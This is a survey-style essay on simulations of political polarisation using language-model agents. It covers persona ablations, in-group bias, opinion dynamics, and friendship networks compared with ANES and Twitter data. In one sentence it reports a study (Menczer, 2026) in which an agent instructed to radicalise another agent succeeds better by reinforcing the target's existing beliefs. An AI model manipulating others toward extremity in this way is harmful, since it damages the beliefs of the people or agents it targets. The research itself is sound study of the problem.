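The salience explanation also implies that other interests should dilute the effect of politics. The researchers tested this by adding "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. Political polarisation stayed the same in every version. Sorting by soccer increased as political sentences were removed, which fits the idea that the remaining sentences gain weight, but the increase was uneven, soon levelled off and never came near the level of political sorting.

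So the result is mixed. If every sentence in a persona carried equal weight, love and hatred of soccer should have divided the agents about as well as love and hatred of a party. But one sentence adds little about ordinary life, and these agents post by commenting on news headlines, which probably give a Democrat more to say than a soccer fan. A stronger test would keep all the political facts and vary only their prominence, for example by showing them to the model only when a post concerns politics. Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from interviews, in which people bring up what matters to them.

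Deleting the party sentence removes information as well as emphasis, so it can't isolate the effect of salience. An agent without a stated party may follow more opponents because politics influences its choices less, or because the model has less information about which side the agent is on.

### Could the cuts merely tune the agents?

Michailidis and colleagues warn against trying the four persona versions and keeping the one whose network comes closest to a target such as 21.5% cross-party ties. They use the human networks as external benchmarks, and they want persona cuts like theirs to measure how far a conclusion depends on the personas, not to find the correct persona.

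The warning is justified. The woman behind the sample persona is a strong Democrat who voted for Biden. Leaving that out makes her description less complete, yet the network looks more realistic. If fuller descriptions produce a less realistic network, there is an error either in how the model acts on a description or in the platform, and the cuts may be hiding that error by adding another.

The platform may well be the cause, because agents apply their partisan preference twice, once when they repost and once when they follow. If they see equal numbers of posts from both parties and have the same preference at both stages, favouring their own side by only 1.9 to 1 each time would produce 21.5% cross-party ties, since 1.9 × 1.9 is about 3.6, close to the ratio of 78.5 to 21.5. Real Twitter users favoured their own side by nearly 3 to 1 in a single decision. Agents that matched the benchmark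 on this platform would therefore be milder partisans than the people they represent.

Survey evidence, which involves no platform, is consistent with this. Michailidis and colleagues cite an earlier test in which political scientists gave ChatGPT the age, sex, race, income, ideology and party of 7,530 real ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and had it answer the thermometer questions for them, 30 times each. The averages over all respondents resembled the real ones. Among partisans, the gap between the parties averaged about 60 points, compared with 55 in the real data, and some groups' ratings were off by 10 to 20 points. Answers also varied far too little between people, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the gap, compared with 31 among the real respondents.

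Those personas had no love or hate lists, and the model still exaggerated. The match that Michailidis and colleagues found after removing the lists may therefore hold only for the models they used. It is also a match of averages. Agents could reproduce the mean gap without reproducing the people who hate the other party or the people who hardly mind it, and a network depends on both.

The political scientists also left politics out of the prompt. Errors for individual respondents grew sharply on the questions about parties and ideological groups, whereas leaving out age, sex, race and income made almost no difference. Statements about party and ideology are therefore the most useful part of the persona for predicting what a particular person thinks, but Michailidis and colleagues had to delete statements of this kind to get a realistic network.

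A newer test by the polling company Verasight had a similar result. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes from four studies that synthetic respondents can reproduce the overall shape of partisan opinion on a few prominent questions, but still fail for subgroups and on almost all other questions. Verasight makes its money surveying real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though it reports having built the strongest synthetic version it could.

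### Bias in models with no party at all

The models might take sides whatever persona they are given. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are meaningless, and models trained on human writing could have learned to do the same. If so, some of the agents' partisanship comes from the model, and rewriting the personas won't remove it.

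Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", and used a classifier to judge their tone. Among models not trained to follow instructions, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". In human writing from the web, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%. The published version (Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 77 models. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind that simulations use, were generally less biased. The method measures tone towards an unspecified "they", not partisan behaviour such as refusing to follow a Republican.

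*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) tested how 20 agents behaved when split into two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents complimented, cooperated with, ignored or criticised randomly drawn partners, and a score from 0 to 1 tracked each agent's trust in every other agent. Lee ran six small open models, 20 times in each condition. In all six models, agents favoured their own group only when they could see the group labels. Their trust in their own group then ended up between 0.014 and 0.100 higher than their trust in the other.

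That bias is reliable but small, and it barely divides a network into groups. Lee linked agents whose mutual trust reached 0.6 and measured how much the links stayed within groups, on a scale that, for two equal groups, is roughly the E-I index with its sign reversed. Qwen3, the most divided model, scored 0.093, so about 45% of its links crossed between groups. If agents ignored the group labels, about 53% of links would cross, because each agent has ten peers in the other group and nine in its own. Four of the six models scored within 0.05 of that chance level. The comparison is limited because Lee's agents did not choose their partners, but the partisan agents' near-total split is far greater.

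In Lee's study, the standard prompt mentioned the labels up to 21 times per turn. When it mentioned them only twice, every model still favoured its own group, but the bias fell to between 34% and 80% of its former size. Making the labels more salient through repetition therefore strengthens the bias, but one mention of each agent's group is enough to produce it.

The size of this bias depends on the task and the model. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. The group label alone led GPT-4o mini, which produced Michailidis and colleagues' main results, to give its own side about 2.7 points more than the other, roughly a 6–4 split. When agents could keep points for themselves, the difference fell to 1.5, and it also shrank in every other model with a sizeable label effect. Agents on the simulated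 platform gave up nothing by reposting or following, so their decisions resemble the first version of the task, where labels mattered most.

Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points evenly with or without a label. Chen then gave the models invented records of earlier rounds. When the record showed each group favouring itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points. When it showed Astra's group favouring the other, Astra favoured the other group by 6.7 points. Sonnet behaved similarly. Opus copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no fixed loyalty to a group.

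On a simulated platform, a feed full of partisans reposting one another is such a record. Interaction could therefore increase segregation among agents with mild personas, even if it can't increase it much among agents that start at the maximum. The flagship models' even split doesn't predict how they would behave as partisans, since a model can ignore the name Kappa and still act on an instruction to hate Republicans.

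Giving a model any persona may also affect its behaviour. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of requests to divide rewards between two arbitrary groups when it had no persona. With a nonpolitical persona, either agreeable or disagreeable, it refused about 2%. The comparison covers only one model and two personas, but it suggests that removing an agent's partisanship doesn't return it to the model's default behaviour, because it still has a persona.

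Small biases in individual agents can also have large effects on a population. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 simple learners, without a language model, who revised their opinions and their trust in one another after every exchange. Even with no group bias, the population split into two hostile camps, but these were unrelated to the learners' group labels. When enough learners slightly favoured their own group, the camps formed along group lines. Biases mostly cannot grow this way on Michailidis and colleagues' platform, because the persona fixes an agent's opinions and the program repeats them at every turn.

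A real party's name brings in many more associations than an invented label, because the model's training text includes a lot about Democrats and Republicans. Hu and colleagues measured the effect such text can have by training small models further on tweets by American partisans. The odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "they" than for "we" before the extra training, and 550% higher after it. Deleting the party sentence from a persona removes one cue to those associations, but the model retains them, and "slightly liberal" can still trigger some of them.

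## Agents given only a left–right position

Michailidis and colleagues deleted the partisan sentences from their personas but kept age, religion, income and many other details. Other researchers have given agents only a position on one issue. Because these agents have no biography to act out, any split into camps must come from their conversations, the model or the wording of the prompts.

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (2025), Piao, Lu and colleagues built a network of 1,000 such agents and reported that it polarised much as people do. Nature Communications published a version under a new title in October 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

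### One round of conversation

Each run covers one of three subjects: which party to support, gun control, or an abortion ban. An agent holds one of five positions, from left through neutral to right. For party support, "left" means strongly supporting the Democrats, "moderate left" means supporting them, and "neutral" means having no tendency. The starting positions form a rough bell curve, with 40% of agents neutral, 20% at each moderate position and 10% at each end.

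The agents also start with about four contacts each, assigned without regard to politics, in a small-world network. Researchers usually build such a network by placing everybody in a ring, linking each member to their nearest neighbours and then redirecting some links to random members, which creates shortcuts. Piao and colleagues redirected only one link in a thousand, so their network began as little more than a ring.

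GPT-3.5 plays every agent, and each round has three stages. First, the agent writes about 50 words of reasons for its position. Then the program shows it the position and reasons of one of its contacts and asks whether it would enjoy continuing to share thoughts with that contact. If it says no, it gets a random new partner. Either way, it can write a message to win the partner over. Finally, the agent reads the messages it has received, picks one of the five positions again and gives new reasons.

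An agent's new position and reasons replace its old ones. An agent that moves from neutral to moderate left is therefore a moderate-left agent in the next round, and nothing in its description would move it back towards neutral. In the survey-based simulations, by contrast, each agent receives the same persona for every decision, regardless of what has happened earlier.

The wording of the last stage may matter too. The researchers tell the agent to assume it cares about the issue and ask whether it has been "persuaded to decide your tendency" before listing the five answers. A neutral agent gets this question right after reading messages meant to persuade it, which is a fairly strong hint to pick a side.

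### From a neutral middle to two camps

Most neutral agents took a side. Their share fell from 40% to 22.5% on party, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the distribution of opinions had visibly changed in fewer than ten rounds. Neutral positions were more common in the human data that Piao and colleagues collected for comparison, where 34% of ANES respondents in 2020 counted as independents, and 11% of Twitter users were neutral on abortion and 9% on gun control. Those Twitter users were probably more opinionated than most people, since they were posting about the subject.

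Contacts within a camp also rose, by between 157% and 383% depending on the issue, until they made up 48.5% to 88.3% of all contacts. Those figures imply a starting share of about 18%, which is what chance gives when 30% of agents are on each side (0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18). Some of the rise comes simply from neutral agents taking sides. If they had all done so, forming two equal camps, and agents had kept choosing partners at random, the share would have reached 50%. A share of 88.3% is well above that and requires agents to prefer their own side.

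Leaving out neutral agents makes simulated networks easier to compare with real ones. Piao and colleagues report that 55% to 82% of contacts were within a camp and 7% to 10% were between opponents. Among agents who had taken a side, therefore, between 8% and 16% of contacts were between opponents, which gives an E-I index between about −0.83 and −0.69. Follows on real networks are less divided, at around −0.6.

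A contact in this simulation is a message to one person, though, so it is more like a reply than a follow. With two equal camps, the agents' 8% to 16% rate of contact with opponents is only a sixth to a third of what chance would produce, whereas Conover and colleagues' Twitter users mentioned opponents at more than two thirds of the chance rate. The agents' messages are divided by political side much as real partisans' retweets are. Asking whether an agent would *enjoy* continuing the conversation probably contributes to this, since people often reply to opponents for other reasons.

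Agents also rated their own side more favourably. Every five rounds, the researchers had each agent rate a random member of its own camp, a neutral agent and an opponent from 1 to 5 and describe each in five adjectives. Opponents got the lowest ratings. Most of the adjectives were still positive, and the negative ones, such as "rigid" and "opinionated", were milder than the descriptions given by Michailidis and colleagues' agents. No prompt told the agents to favour their own camp, but they knew only where the others stood on the disputed issue and why, so the ratings had little else to depend on.

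Agents became more extreme after hearing from more extreme members of their own camp, which Piao and colleagues call an echo-chamber effect. Hearing from opponents did not reliably make them more moderate, and 0.8% to 2.1% of agents moved further from their opponents. Social scientists call this a backfire effect, and they still disagree about how often it happens in people. It was too rare among the agents to account for much of the split.

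### Why the camps leaned left

The left-leaning camp ended up larger on all three issues. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents who held the same opinion and had one try to persuade the other of it. These conversations should not have changed anyone's opinion, but right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right.

In the transcripts, some agents contradicted the position they were given. A neutral agent wrote that it strongly supported the Democratic Party. An agent on the right, asked for reasons to support its view, wrote that the Democrats had stronger policies on economic growth and national security. Another, urged by a conservative friend to stay conservative, concluded that liberals better matched its belief in personal responsibility and individual freedom. Right-leaning agents made such mistakes significantly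 more often than left-leaning ones.

The direction of the lean depends on the model. GPT-4o and the Chinese model ChatGLM also leaned left, but Meta's Llama-3 leaned right. Claude 3 answered only about 10% of the political questions, so Piao and colleagues dropped it. All the models they kept produced two camps, as did a network of 2,000 agents and a network that began with 80% of agents neutral and none at either end. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, weakened the split, mainly because agents changed partners less often.

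### The self-check and changes of mind

Piao and colleagues removed the skew by making agents check their own work. After each stage, the program prompts the model to judge whether what it has just written is acceptable, and to try again if not. An agent's reasons must reveal the position it holds, its message must be persuasive enough to win over the partner, and a new opinion must be a "plausible and valid" change, given the old opinion and the messages received. An agent that runs out of attempts does nothing at that stage.

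The two camps ended up about the same size with the check in place. Piao and colleagues conclude that polarisation comes from the agents' interaction, not from the model's bias. This holds up reasonably well for polarisation itself, since agents polarised at about the same speed with and without the check, but less well for the balance between the camps.

Consider how they measure success. Their self-inconsistency rate comes from the pair experiment, in which both agents hold the same opinion:

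rate = (1/5) Σ P(*k*, *k′*) × |*k* − *k′*|

Here P(*k*, *k′*) is the probability that an agent moves from position *k* to position *k′* after one conversation, with positions numbered from −2 to 2 and the sum taken over all pairs. The rate is zero, a perfect score, only if no agent moves. The check lowered the rate by between 9% and 52%, depending on the issue.

The check on new opinions is also one-sided. The researchers tell the model that it has been persuaded to move from one position to another and ask it to reconsider whether this makes sense. They do not ask an agent that ignored everything it heard whether keeping its position makes sense. More than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once, and for opinions on party an agent needed over four retries on average.

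A much blunter instruction can almost stop agents from changing their opinions. In *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), 100 agents discussed questions such as whether AI should have human rights. When every persona included a sentence describing the agent as stubborn and always thinking it was right, opinions after ten rounds were almost identical to those at the start. In a regression, an agent's own earlier opinion had a weight of 0.999 and the opinions around it 0.009. Without that sentence, the weights were 0.724 and 0.526.

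Piao and colleagues' check restricts agents less, because neutral agents still left the middle in large numbers. It probably stops partisans from switching sides. The run began with 30% of agents on each side, so if few of them switch and the neutral agents divide evenly, the camps end up the same size. Starting with unequal camps, say 40% left and 20% right, would test this. The inequality should persist if the check holds agents in their camps, but conversation could still shift the balance if the check only corrects the model's bias.

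Real partisans rarely switch parties, so holding agents in place may be realistic. But it would be an assumption, like the fixed persona of a survey-based agent, and the level finish would not count as something the agents produced.

The agents' similarity to human data tells us little about whether they reproduce real political divisions, because the human data vary so much. Piao and colleagues divided agents and people into left, neutral and right, and found that the agents differed from three Twitter datasets by 0.21 on average. The human datasets differed from one another by 0.45, with the left ahead by 49 percentage points in one and the right ahead by five in another.

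### Attempts to undo the split

Piao and colleagues then tested five remedies on the polarised network that had discussed party. In each test, they applied one remedy for five rounds, starting at round 35. All five lowered the researchers' polarisation score.

The score is the average distance from neutral, Σ |*k*| × *f*(*k*), where *f*(*k*) is the share of agents at position *k*. It runs from 0 to 2 and started at 0.8. It measures how extreme the agents are, not how divided, so it would be 2 if every agent were on the far left. Agents discussing whether the Earth is flat all came to oppose the idea strongly within ten rounds. Piao and colleagues rightly describe this as a consensus, but on their score it would count as total polarisation.

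Telling agents that they did not have confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing views, reduced the score most, by 11.8%. A neutral influencer who messaged everybody reduced it by 8.8%, and letting agents hear only from moderate opponents reduced it by about 2%. Pairing agents with random partners affected only the right-leaning camp. The remaining remedy was telling agents to be open to partners with different views. Piao and colleagues call its effect limited in the preprint's main text but rank it among the two best remedies in the supplement.

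They infer that encouraging open-mindedness works better than changing the network. For these agents that is nearly true by construction, because the program can write open-mindedness into a prompt and the model will act on it, which nobody can do to a person. The influencer is closer to something a platform could try, but it could supply up to two messages to an agent with around four contacts, or about a third of what the agent read, and no news outlet has that kind of reach.

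The ordering agrees with the survey-based work, in which changing the personas affected party sorting far more than changing the feed did.

### Groups that drift together

Two other experiments produced the opposite of polarisation. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave ten agents full personas, including political leanings, and starting opinions spread evenly from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). At each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted. All 15 topics had a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. A second language model turned the reactions into numbers.

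Agents drifted towards the truth and towards agreement with each other. On false claims, their average opinion ended at −1.33, and the standard deviation, a measure of their disagreement, fell from 1.49 to 0.60. On true claims, the average was a weaker 0.52. Even ten agents who all began convinced that global warming was a hoax ended up rejecting the idea. When Chuang and colleagues repeatedly asked agents for their opinions without letting them interact, the answers moved the same way. Much of the drift therefore comes from the model returning to the answers it would give without a persona.

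The drift weakened when the researchers told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and dismiss the rest. The standard deviation ended at 1.24 on false claims and 1.52 on true ones. Chuang and colleagues describe this as fragmentation, but the standard deviation had started at 1.49, so the instruction mostly preserved the disagreement the agents already had.

Their topics might explain the whole result, because models learn in training to correct falsehoods. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, used political subjects where that explanation is less likely to apply: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas, had two or three agents debate at a time, and asked them between rounds to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. Some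 debates also included a "default" agent, described only as an American.

The default agent hardly changed its position, and the partisans moved towards it. On three of the four subjects it leaned towards the Democratic view, so Republicans moved the most. The partisans shifted in the same way when the default agent took no part, and even when two Republicans talked only to each other. Discussion between like-minded people tends to have the opposite effect. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England where groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

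They then showed that the model's own leaning was the cause. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral on 2,000 answers a partisan agent had given to political questions, then reran the debates with the original personas. After training on Republican answers, all the agents, including the Democrats, shifted in the Republican direction. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

### Who talks to whom, and what they remember

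All three teams got their main results from versions of GPT-3.5, so the model isn't the obvious explanation for their conflicting results. Their designs differ in several other ways.

| Simulation | Agents | Who hears whom | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues | 1,000 | Agents keep or reject partners | Party, guns, abortion | Two camps |
| Piao and colleagues, flat Earth | Not varied | Agents keep or reject partners | Settled fact | Consensus |
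| Piao and colleagues, altered network | Not varied | Fixed or random partners | Political issue | One camp with about 75% |
| Ohagi, GPT-4, weaker echo chamber | 100 | Mild preference for own side | Rights for AI | 99% at one extreme |
| Ohagi, GPT-4, stronger echo chamber | 100 | Strong preference for own side | Rights for AI | 55% and 45% at opposite extremes |
| Chuang and colleagues | 10 | Random pairs | Settled facts | Consensus near the truth |
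| Taubenfeld and colleagues | 2–3 | Everybody hears everybody | Four political issues | Drift to the model's view |

The topic under discussion explains at least part of the difference between Piao's and Chuang's results, since Piao and colleagues' own agents agreed at once when the question had a factual answer. It doesn't explain the results of Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates, which covered subjects as contentious as abortion.

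Agents' choice of whom to talk to explains more. When Piao and colleagues fixed each agent's contacts or drew them at random instead of letting agents choose, a single camp took over about three quarters of the network. Ohagi found the same contrast by changing one number in the rule that decides whom agents hear. A higher value made agents more likely to meet others on their own side with stronger views, and a population that otherwise agreed almost unanimously split into two extremes. Piao and colleagues' agents chose their own contacts while Ohagi's were assigned by the rule, but in both studies agents shielded from the other side did not merge with it.

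Group size also affects whether agents converge. When Ohagi cut the group to ten, agents who each heard five others could no longer avoid the opposing side, and they always converged. Chuang and colleagues also used ten agents, but their results held with 20. Group size alone can matter even when the task isn't political. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents tried to pick the same word, and their interaction could strengthen a model's preference, create one or reverse it. According to a summary by the research group NERDS (2026), the group size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

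None of this explains why two Republican agents moderate their views in private. The studies agree on this more than they seem to. Piao and colleagues' paired agents were in a setup close to a same-party debate, and before the self-check they also drifted towards the model's leaning. The self-check then suppressed that drift, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues used no such check.

Memory may explain some of the remaining difference. Taubenfeld and colleagues' agents kept their original personas throughout and did not see their own earlier ratings, so a shift in one round was not recorded for the next. In Piao and colleagues' network, each shift became the agent's new identity. The messages also differed because Piao and colleagues told agents to persuade one another, and arguments from a friend on the same side give an agent a reason to become more extreme. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*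 (Menczer, 2026) reports that an agent instructed to make another more extreme was more successful when it reinforced a belief the target already held than when it promoted one the target cared little about.

Even without such pressure, like-minded agents do not always moderate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), same-party agents strengthened each other's views on some topics, contrary to what Taubenfeld and colleagues found. Agents can also drift right instead of left. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and found that discussing political statements often moved them to the right. Predicting where a group of agents will end up requires knowing where the particular model starts.

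The uniformity of these agents may also exaggerate how sharply they divide into camps. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the agents' personalities in 991 simulations of 100 agents each, across six models. Societies with varied personalities held a wider range of opinions and disagreed more than societies of similar agents, but they were less segregated and had weaker echo chambers. Piao and colleagues' agents differ only in their opinions and the messages they have exchanged, so they have few reasons to keep talking to someone on the other side.

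## Agents choosing friends, checked against a survey

Some researchers have tested which friends agents choose without simulating a platform where agents post, argue or read a feed. They give the model a persona, show it descriptions of other people and ask which of them it would befriend. If the resulting network still splits by party, the split comes from how the model chooses.

### Three ways to ask for a network

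Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, tried this with 50 invented Americans. The researchers drew each persona's gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and party from US population statistics. The sample has 24 Democrats and 26 Republicans, and the personas include no opinions, votes or hatreds.

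The researchers compared three prompts. The Global prompt lists all 50 people and asks the model to write out every pair of friends at once. The Local prompt gives the model one identity at a time, such as a 48-year-old Hispanic Protestant Democrat, lists the other 49 people and asks whom he will befriend. The Sequential prompt adds each person's current number of friends to the list, so early choices can affect later ones. With the Local and Sequential prompts, two people become friends if either picks the other.

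Chang and colleagues generated 30 networks per prompt with GPT-3.5 and compared them with eight real friendship networks, including those of physicians, prison inmates and karate club members. The Global networks had too few ties and too little clustering, the tendency of one person's friends to know each other. The Local and Sequential networks overlapped with the real ones on every overall measure, and the Sequential networks also came close to the real pattern of a few people having far more friends than most. The distance between generated and real networks, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.33 for the Sequential prompt. The best of three standard mathematical models scored 0.50, even though the researchers had fitted it to the real networks.

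This realism depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 produced the most realistic networks of the six models, while the other five (GPT-4o and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) gave agents far too many friends. Telling each agent to choose a specific number of friends, drawn at random with an average of five, largely fixed that. Even then, the networks from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B often split into two unconnected groups, one for each party.

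### Party ahead of race and religion

To measure homophily, Chang and colleagues divided the share of ties that cross a group boundary by the share expected if people chose at random. A ratio of 1 means the trait makes no difference, and 0 means nobody has a friend from another group. For age, they compared average age gaps instead. The human figures in this table come from their survey of earlier research. The party figure is based on Twitter follows, and the others on the people Americans named in the 2004 General Social Survey.

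| Trait | Local | Sequential | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Religion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Age | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The agents choose friends by party more than real Americans do, by religion less, and by race far less. Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have steered the models away from using race or religion to choose friends, though they did not test this.

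With 24 Democrats and 26 Republicans, about 51% of ties would cross party lines by chance. Given the ratios, 9% of ties crossed in the Local networks and 17% in the Sequential ones, which gives E-I indices of about −0.82 and −0.65. The Sequential index is fairly close to the −0.59 among politically engaged Twitter users. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party ties.

To test whether party looked important only because it overlaps with race and religion, the researchers shuffled the traits at random, so that race and religion no longer helped predict party. Party remained the strongest influence by far. It also stayed the strongest when the personas contained only one trait, or party and one other. When the model had to give a reason for each friend it chose, its reasons included party 86.7% of the time, religion 43.0%, age 21.8%, race 12.1% and gender 7.3%. A model's stated reasons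 are unreliable evidence of what caused its choices, but here they agree with the other tests.

Giving the personas interests did not help. GPT-4o wrote the interests, which mostly reflected party affiliation. It gave "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, and "conservative politics" to 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. Adding "Pay attention to all demographics" to the prompt also made no significant difference.

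### What the Twitter score measures

Chang and colleagues also compared their networks with Twitter using a polarisation score that Garimella and Weber (2017), in *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter*, had used for follows:

p = 2 × |0.5 − L / (L + R)|

L is one plus the number of left-leaning accounts a person follows, and R is one plus the number of right-leaning ones. The score is 0 when L and R are equal and approaches 1 for someone who follows many accounts, all on one side. The agents averaged 0.639 with the Local prompt and 0.515 with the Sequential prompt, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 for Twitter follows.

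That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Twitter figure is based on follows of public accounts rather than on friendships. Garimella and Weber counted follows of 12 accounts belonging to politicians and parties and, separately, 26 belonging to news outlets and commentators, between 2009 and 2016. Someone who followed Barack Obama and no other politician on the list has L = 2 and R = 1, and scores 0.33. An agent with five Democratic friends and two Republicans has L = 6 and R = 3, and also scores 0.33. Adding one to each count sensibly keeps a single follow from counting as total polarisation, but it can also give a low score to completely one-sided users who follow few of the listed accounts.

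The score would also be well above zero if agents ignored politics, because small groups are often lopsided by chance. Agents in the Sequential networks had about seven friends each. If they chose that many at random from two parties of equal size, they would still average about 0.24.

The other comparisons are more informative and support the same conclusion. The agents scored 0.73 on the isolation index with the Local prompt and 0.53 with the Sequential one, compared with 0.40 for Halberstam and Knight's Twitter users. Earlier offline studies that Chang and colleagues cite found 0.24 among relatives and 0.39 among people who discuss politics together. These offline figures are arguably the better benchmark because the agents were choosing friends, and the agents exceed them by more.

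These figures are averages over a network, and individual agents varied a lot. In the Sequential networks, the agent with the least mixed friends was a 75-year-old white Democratic woman with no religion, 91% of whose friends were Democrats. For a 38-year-old white Protestant Democratic woman, the share was 72%. Chang and colleagues could not check whether either share was realistic for such a person, because they had invented the personas and the data on the eight real networks did not include party.

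### One hundred people who described their own friends

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate ANES study of social media, run between 2020 and 2022. The study asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The researchers sampled 100 respondents to match the adult population and turned them into personas. Each agent then chose friends from among the other 99, and the researchers compared those friends with what the real person had reported.

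Each persona contains the respondent's age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, state, religion and 2020 vote, but not their answers about friends. The vote is the only explicitly political fact in it. The sample has 43 Biden voters, 34 Trump voters, 3 who voted for someone else and 20 who did not vote.

The pairwise prompt shows the model one candidate at a time, and the model answers yes or no. The list prompts show it 5, 10, 25 or 50 candidates, and it returns the ID numbers of those it would befriend. With every prompt, each agent considers every other agent exactly once. The researchers ran each combination of five open models, five prompts, two temperatures and two orders for the persona facts ten times, producing 1,000 networks.

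Each run yields two networks. The nomination network contains every choice the agents made, returned or not, and the reciprocal network keeps only the pairs who chose each other. Political assortativity measures sorting by vote, with 0 for none beyond chance and 1 when every tie joins people who voted alike. When Llama 3.1 8B chose from lists of 25, with the vote listed first in the persona, assortativity was 0.47 in the nomination networks and 0.92 in the reciprocal ones. Requiring both agents to choose each other applies the partisan preference twice, as the repost-then-follow rule does on Larooij and Törnberg's platform.

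### Five tests of structure

Tonin and colleagues first tested whether the reciprocal networks had a plausible shape. They took 57 real friendship networks from 13 datasets and, for each of five measures, found the range covering the middle 95% of values. A generated network passes if its values fall within all five ranges.

| Measure | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Average number of friends | 0.7 to 11.4 |
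| Clustering | 0 to 0.57 |
| Share of people in the largest connected group | 0.11 to 1 |
| Average number of steps between people, adjusted for network size | 0.48 to 2.14 |
| Modularity (how clearly the network divides into communities) | 0.21 to 0.88 |

Of the 1,000 networks, 332 passed all five tests. Most of the ranges are wide, and the other 668 networks all failed because their agents had too many friends.

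The number of friends depended on how many candidates an agent saw at a time. Llama 3.1 70B gave its agents about 24 mutual friends each when they chose from lists of five, and about nine when they chose from lists of 50. The models presumably tend to pick somebody from every list, and shorter lists mean more lists. The share of networks that passed was 2% for the pairwise prompt and zero for lists of five, then rose to 20%, 64% and 80% as the lists grew. Across models, the share ranged from 61% for the smaller Qwen model to zero for Mistral 7B, which gave agents too many friends with every prompt. None of these tests involves politics, so a network can pass them all even if its agents have an unrealistic mix of Democratic and Republican friends.

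### Person by person

For the political comparison, Tonin and colleagues used the nomination networks to calculate what share of each agent's chosen friends were Republicans. They converted that share to the survey's scale in five equal bands, so that 0 to 20% counts as 1 and 80 to 100% as 5, and subtracted the respondent's own answer. For example, if a woman gave Republicans a 2 in the survey and her agent picked 20 friends, one of them a Republican, the agent scores 1 and the error is −1. They did the same for Democrats and averaged the errors within each group of voters.

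Real voters reported that their friends and family were politically quite mixed. The published errors imply that Democratic voters averaged about 3.5 for Democrats and 2.1 for Republicans, while Republican voters averaged 3.3 for Republicans and 2.4 for Democrats. The next table shows how far the agents were from these figures with lists of 25, the vote placed first in the persona, and the lower temperature.

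| Model | Democrats' Democratic friends | Democrats' Republican friends | Republicans' Democratic friends | Republicans' Republican friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.47 | −1.12 | −1.44 | +1.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.49 | −1.12 | −1.01 | +1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.86 | −0.88 | −1.14 | +0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.58 | −0.95 | −0.64 | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.54 |

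Both Llama models and the larger Qwen separate the parties too much. Llama 3.1 70B's errors are close to the largest possible on this scale, with its Democrats choosing almost only Democrats and its Republicans almost only Republicans. These agents never communicated, so stating a single vote in the persona was enough to produce an extreme split. Michailidis and colleagues' networks became more mixed when the vote was the only partisan statement left, but they used a different model and let agents see one another's posts.

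The smaller Qwen and Mistral 7B mostly give personas fewer Republican friends than the survey found. For Republican personas, much of this gap may come from choosing friends with little regard to party rather than from avoiding Republicans. The sample has fewer Republicans than Democrats, so if a Republican ignored politics when choosing friends, about a third of those friends would be Republicans. That is a 2 on the scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.3. With the pairwise prompt, Mistral accepted almost everyone, and its Republican personas scored 1.27 points too low on Republican friends.

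In the same run, a network in which almost everybody befriends everybody is closer to the survey on the averages than Llama 3.1 70B's segregated one. A more accurate network can therefore still have an implausible structure. Tonin and colleagues found that the pairwise prompt came closer to the survey for several models, but only 2% of its networks passed the structural tests.

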